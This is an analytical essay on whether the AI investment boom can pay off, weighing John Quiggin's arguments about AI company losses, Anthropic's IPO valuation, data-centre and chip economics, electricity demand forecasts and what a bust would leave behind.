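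OpenAI is much further from a profit. Its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion even as its margin improved, which means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue. Alex SL argued that investors are subsidising chatbot users, who will switch to a cheaper provider as soon as any company raises its prices enough to make money. Some of OpenAI's revenue might therefore disappear if it charged enough to cover its costs. The argument applies less to Anthropic, whose adjusted profit suggests that its customers are paying for most of what they use.

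Whether AI companies can earn enough depends a good deal on whether training new models is a running cost or an investment that can one day stop. Quiggin left training out of OpenAI's current costs because, in his view, the training budget is for hyperscaling, and a developer can keep an existing LLM up to date with a web crawl like Google's. Alex SL replied that material from a web search is available to the model only during a conversation, so companies must keep training and should count the expense as a cost of revenue. Alex SL has the better argument commercially, because if free models are only a year behind, as Quiggin believes, a company that stops training will soon be selling something its customers can get for almost nothing. This supports Quiggin's larger case, because it means that profit figures that leave out training are too high.

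### What Anthropic's share price requires

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, so Quiggin's method can now be applied to an actual price. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026) gave the valuation on a "fully diluted" basis, which includes shares the company may still have to issue. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the price rose 17 per cent on the first day to just over $97. The company was then worth about $1.76 trillion.

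At 30 times profit, that valuation requires a profit of about $59 billion a year. To earn that, Anthropic would need revenue of $196 billion at a 30 per cent margin, or $117 billion at 50 per cent. Its third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year, so sales would have to rise to between 1.7 and 2.9 times that level. If sales kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, they would pass the higher figure within three quarters. At 10 per cent a quarter, that would take nearly three years. Profit would have to grow much more than sales. Adjusted profit is about $10 billion a year before tax, so investors were paying more than 170 times that amount.

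Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to its filing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Only $70 billion falls due within twelve months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September and raised another $81.3 billion in the listing, so it can comfortably meet next year's bills. It will need money from customers or new investors to cover the rest. Long-term contracts should make Anthropic's computing cheaper if demand keeps growing, but they would leave it with very large fixed costs if demand stalled.

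Anthropic hopes to find the customers in knowledge work. *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh* (Scherer, 2026) quotes a passage from the filing that values the work knowledge workers did in 2025 at more than $40 trillion worldwide. Revenue of $196 billion would be only about half a per cent of that. But the $40 trillion is the value of people's work, not employers' budget for software, and Anthropic will have to share whatever AI adds to it with customers and competitors. Scherer takes the passage to mean that AI could do virtually all knowledge work, and sees no evidence that it can replace large numbers of workers. Anthropic is more modest about the near term, when it expects to make knowledge workers more productive.

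### Data centres and the life of a chip

Most of the money for data centres comes from larger companies. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) says four large technology companies planned to spend more than $740 billion on them in 2026. Alphabet alone planned to spend up to $190 billion, and set out to raise $80 billion by selling shares to help pay for its investments. Hewitt saw an early sign of strain in July, when Meta chose to rent out much of its computing capacity instead of using it for its own models.

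The revenue needed to justify this spending depends on how long the equipment lasts, which owners of AI chips and their critics dispute. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused the big technology companies of inflating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years, although Nvidia releases a new generation every two or three. Nvidia replied that its customers' assumption of four to six years matched their experience, and that chips from 2020 were still in heavy use. Both sides can be right about the hardware, because a chip can keep working for years after newer ones have made it expensive to run by comparison. Investors' returns depend on how much customers will pay to use these older chips.

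Suppose that two-thirds of the $740 billion goes on chips and other computing equipment, and the rest on buildings that last 20 years. The companies must then recover about $95 billion a year if the equipment lasts six years, or about $177 billion if it lasts three. Those figures cover a single year's purchases and leave out electricity, staff and any return to investors. Anthropic and OpenAI together have revenue of $108 billion a year, which must also pay for research and salaries. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the giants, whose data centres also run search engines, advertising and ordinary cloud services, but it shows why it matters so much how long the equipment lasts.

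Quiggin has not joined this dispute, beyond a passing remark that the chips are short-lived. He appears to have written nothing about Nvidia's valuation, or about January 2025, when alarm over DeepSeek's cheap model cut it by almost $600 billion in a day. Storm's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, which argues that the data-centre boom is a bubble, puts the company's value at $5 trillion by October 2025. At Quiggin's multiple of 30, Nvidia would need yearly profits of about $167 billion to justify that value. Quiggin calculates the AI companies' total costs at $350 billion, and Nvidia's profit would be nearly half of that if these companies were its only customers. Cheaper chips would help the AI companies reach the margins their share prices require, but would make Nvidia's share price harder to justify.

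## What would a bust do, and what would it leave behind?

Quiggin wrote about AI's electricity use well before his calculation of June 2026. In 2024 he published an article in RenewEconomy, an Australian clean energy news site, and reposted it on Crooked Timber on 30 November. Forecasters were suggesting that AI would take between 9 and 25 per cent of US electricity by 2032. Quiggin compared these forecasts with the 1999 Forbes forecast about personal computers and a 2007 report in which the US Environmental Protection Agency predicted that demand would double every five years. He said information technology's actual share of electricity use had stayed between 1 and 2 per cent throughout.

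He also explained why people keep believing such forecasts. Coal and gas producers want to show a growing need that solar and wind cannot meet. Advocates of "degrowth", who think economies should stop growing, don't want to concede that an information economy can grow sustainably. An electricity crisis is also much easier to picture than an AI apocalypse. He may be right about these reasons, but the forecasts could still prove correct.

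AI accounted for only 5 to 10 per cent of business spending on information technology. Quiggin allowed that spending on AI might grow tenfold by 2030, but he thought this would only double the sector's electricity use and that better efficiency would offset much of the increase.

### The record since 2024

Worldwide, the argument has held up fairly well. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which publishes the most widely used figures, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and forecasts that they will use about 950 TWh in 2030. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity and attributes about a third of that to AI. Data centres' share was still within Quiggin's historical range, and the IEA's central forecast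 is the doubling he had allowed for.

Quiggin's figure has been much less accurate for the United States. Our World in Data estimates that data centres used 5 per cent of US electricity in 2025 and that AI alone probably used about 2 per cent, as large a share as Quiggin had given for the whole sector. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) forecasts that all data centres will use 11.8 per cent by 2030, within a range of 9.5 to 15.3 per cent. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) expects 9 to 17 per cent and has raised its estimates by about 60 per cent in two years, according to Marshall's *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (2026).

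These American forecasts cover all data centres, while the range Quiggin doubted was for AI. In the IEA's world forecast, AI accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in data-centre demand. If AI accounts for between two-thirds and all of that growth in America, it will use roughly 7 to 9 per cent of US electricity in 2030, based on Berkeley Lab's central figure. The bottom of the range Quiggin doubted now looks plausible, though the top still looks far-fetched.

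| Share of electricity | 2025 | 2030 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI, world | 0.5% | about 1.5% |
| All data centres, world | 1.5% | about 3% |
| AI, United States | about 2% | 7–9% (rough estimate) |
| All data centres, United States | about 5% | 9–17% |

Quiggin was right that AI would become more efficient. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given task has dropped at least tenfold a year. But users have moved on to tasks that need more energy. According to estimates collected by Our World in Data, a typical ChatGPT question uses about 0.3 watt-hours, while a request to an agent that reasons through its steps uses around 50.

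In June 2026 Quiggin was still underestimating AI's electricity use in the United States. He put it at 1 per cent of the country's electricity in 2025 and expected 2 per cent by 2030, using the US Energy Information Administration's growth rate of 15 per cent a year. The International Energy Agency expects AI's electricity use worldwide to triple in five years, which is about 25 per cent a year.

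The EIA's long-term outlook is more favourable to him. EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) projects that servers will use between 446 and 818 TWh by 2050. The American Public Power Association reports that the same outlook projects total US electricity consumption growing by 0.9 to 1.6 per cent a year. If low server use is paired with low total growth, and high with high, servers would use about 8.5 to 13 per cent of US electricity in 2050, not counting cooling. Berkeley Lab forecasts that data centres will reach that level twenty years sooner.

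Some demand forecasts count projects that will never be built. Australia's energy market operator received requests to connect 44 gigawatts (GW) of data centres, and Oxford Economics' *Estimating Data Centre 'Phantom Demand'* (2025) judged all but about 6 GW of that to be "phantom demand". Berkeley Lab avoids the worst of this problem by basing its forecast on planned shipments of computing equipment. But companies can cancel equipment orders too, so such a forecast largely assumes that the boom continues.

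The other prediction in the 2024 article, that the AI boom was probably already reaching a plateau, was wrong. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50 per cent in 2025 alone. Capital expenditure by the largest technology companies passed $400 billion that year, and the IEA expected it to grow by another 75 per cent in 2026. Quiggin had also called a plateau "highly likely" sooner or later, and that prediction could still prove right.

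### Power stations without customers

By June 2026 Quiggin expected that if the boom ended, power stations built for data centres would quickly become unviable, "leaving a legacy of stranded assets". Most would burn gas, and he thought they would obstruct the move to clean energy.

He does not explain how an unwanted power station would obstruct anything, but it would lower the price that a new wind or solar farm can expect. The owner of a finished gas plant, like the owner of a finished data centre, will accept any price above running costs. Many American utilities also recover the cost of their plants through customers' bills over decades, which gives them a reason to keep old plants open.

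Gas seems to be the likely fuel. Quiggin noted in his 2024 repost that the technology companies' nuclear plans came to about 1 GW each, the output of one standard reactor. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) finds that gas dominates new supply unless policies change or companies honour their clean-energy commitments. Garrett Wollman, commenting on the June post, said that utilities have a backlog of five to ten years, so developers are building their own fossil-fuel plants on site.

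The gas-fired capacity at risk is still modest. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas capacity to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, which already has roughly 500 GW of gas-fired capacity. Only about a fifth of the American on-site projects had begun clearing land or building. This fits Quiggin's remark that the hype had not yet produced a comparable boom in power stations.

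On-site plants also complicate his argument. Without a grid connection, a plant loses its only customer when the data centre closes, but it also cannot undercut a wind farm. The owner might sell the plant's turbines, since orders for them rose 70 per cent in 2025 and they are in short supply.

Plants on the grid could obstruct clean energy, as Quiggin fears, but they are less likely to stand idle. In *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*, Marshall (2026) reports that data centres will account for more than 40 per cent of growth in US demand over five years. Other users account for the rest, perhaps more than half, and could take up some of the surplus.

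A local surplus would be harder to absorb. Data centres use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and if many of them closed, households there could end up paying for plants and power lines they don't need. *What happens to data centres when the AI bubble pops*, from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, describes a state law that makes data centres pay their full cost of service and protects other customers from stranded costs. Wisconsin was considering a rule requiring data centres to put up financial security in advance. Quiggin thinks the shifting of costs onto existing customers can be fixed, presumably by measures like these.

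### Too much power, or no use at all

Quiggin sees a contradiction between two common criticisms of AI. Some critics warn that it will consume a catastrophic amount of electricity, while many complain that it produces useless slop. If AI is useless, customers won't pay for it, and companies that can't sell it will stop buying power for it. It could take half the country's electricity only if a great many people found it worth paying for.

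He partly resolves the contradiction with Sturgeon's Law, the science-fiction writer's maxim that 90 per cent of everything is crud. People could use AI enormously, and get value from it, even if most of the output was bad. Another possible explanation, which he does not mention, is that investors can pay for electricity long before customers do. If investors are subsidising chatbots, as Alex SL argued, electricity use is higher than it would be if users had to cover the cost. A product of little value could therefore consume a lot of power for several years, until the money ran out. That is close to Quiggin's own account of the boom, so the two criticisms contradict each other only in the long run.

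Quiggin thinks the country should not build data centres rapidly, whether the hyperscalers succeed or fail. If they succeed, the growth in electricity demand will be disastrous, and if they fail, the power stations will be a waste. His argument leaves out a middle case in which AI is valuable enough to pay for its power but uses a tenth of US electricity rather than half. That load would be hard to supply cleanly but not obviously a disaster, and it is roughly what American forecasts now project.

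Quiggin's recommendation is to "abandon massive expenditure on hyperscaling" and learn how to use and manage AI for the best ratio of benefits to costs, but he proposes no law or tax to bring this about. Tech Policy Press' *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* makes a similar but more specific recommendation that public agencies support the use of AI in health care, education and government services instead of the construction of ever larger models. It also suggests that governments look into buying distressed energy infrastructure for public purposes.

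The AI that Quiggin wants people to learn to use is a product of earlier hyperscaling, as are many of the coding and mathematical abilities he credited in November 2026. If developers had taken his advice in 2024, he would have had less to recommend. He could answer that the next round of spending will buy much less than the last one did, but that is a forecast about technology, and his electricity figures are not evidence for or against it.

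### Railways, fibre and chips

Investors in earlier booms often lost their money but left something useful behind. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s ruined many shareholders, but trains still run on many of the lines. The dot-com boom left a vast amount of optical fibre, the glass cable that carries internet traffic. According to the Levy Institute's *Minsky’s Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash*, much of that fibre lay unused until the AI boom created a need for it.

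Fibre could go unused for up to 25 years and still be useful, but AI chips lose their value much sooner. If two-thirds of the cost of a data centre went on equipment that is worthless after six years, and the rest on a building that lasts twenty, the data centre would retain about 23 per cent of its original value six years after opening. A cable with a life of 25 years would retain 76 per cent after the same period. A bust would make computing very cheap for a few years, which would be good for universities and small firms, but they would have to find uses for it quickly.

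The buildings and their grid connections would last longer than the chips, and a connection is valuable when new ones take years to get. But the buildings may become obsolete faster than ordinary buildings. The IEA says the power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027, so a hall designed for today's chips may lack the wiring and cooling that later chips need.

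Trained models would survive a bust too. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it after its developer goes bankrupt, although the information in it will slowly go out of date. For someone with Quiggin's priorities, this may be the most important thing a bust would leave behind, because people could keep learning to use AI after the building stopped.

### Who would bear the losses?

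Quiggin does not appear to have forecast a recession, mass unemployment or a financial crisis after an AI bust. The "years-long depression" mentioned under his June post is Alex SL's prediction. Others have said more about the wider economy, and they disagree.

A bust would most directly reduce investment. A 75 per cent rise from $400 billion would bring capital expenditure to about $700 billion in 2026, or 2.3 per cent of US output. Halving that would remove spending equal to a little over 1 per cent of output, though some of the loss would fall on foreign chip makers and builders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) cites Deutsche Bank's September 2025 warning that the United States might already be in recession without AI spending.

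How far the damage spreads depends largely on who paid for the investment. If a company builds a $10 billion data centre with its own money and the value falls to $5 billion, its shareholders lose $5 billion and the damage mostly stops there. If it borrowed $8 billion against the building, a default could cost the lenders $3 billion, and they may then lend less to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. This is a large part of why the dot-com crash, which fell mainly on shareholders, led to a mild American recession, while the collapse of mortgage lending in 2008 led to a severe one.

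In 2025 there was a good argument that AI resembled neither. IEEE ComSoc's *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) pointed out that today's technology giants generate far more cash than the companies that laid fibre in the 1990s. That is still true, but the IEA says data-centre investment now exceeds what companies can fund from their own balance sheets.

The pace of building therefore depends on sentiment in the capital markets, which could change quickly. The Bank of England has warned of a possible "sudden correction" in the market, particularly for technology companies, according to Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*.

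Luci Ellis, the chief economist of the Australian bank Westpac, is calmer. In Westpac's *AI-carus* (2026), published in July, she described the risk as a technology boom, which may not be a classic bubble, in which hype, competition and fear of missing out push costs too high. She thought a downswing in prices and investment was likely, but that it "need not end in meltdown". She also expected physical constraints to help bring the boom down. Shortages of turbines, chips and grid connections might then reduce the surplus left after a bust by limiting what companies can build.

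A downswing could become more dangerous as debt accumulates. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) argued in November that the longer the investment and financial engineering continue, the more harm the end of the boom is likely to do. That is a reason to follow Quiggin's advice early, but if companies abandoned hyperscaling all at once, the economy would lose the same investment spending as in a bust. A gradual halt would do less harm.
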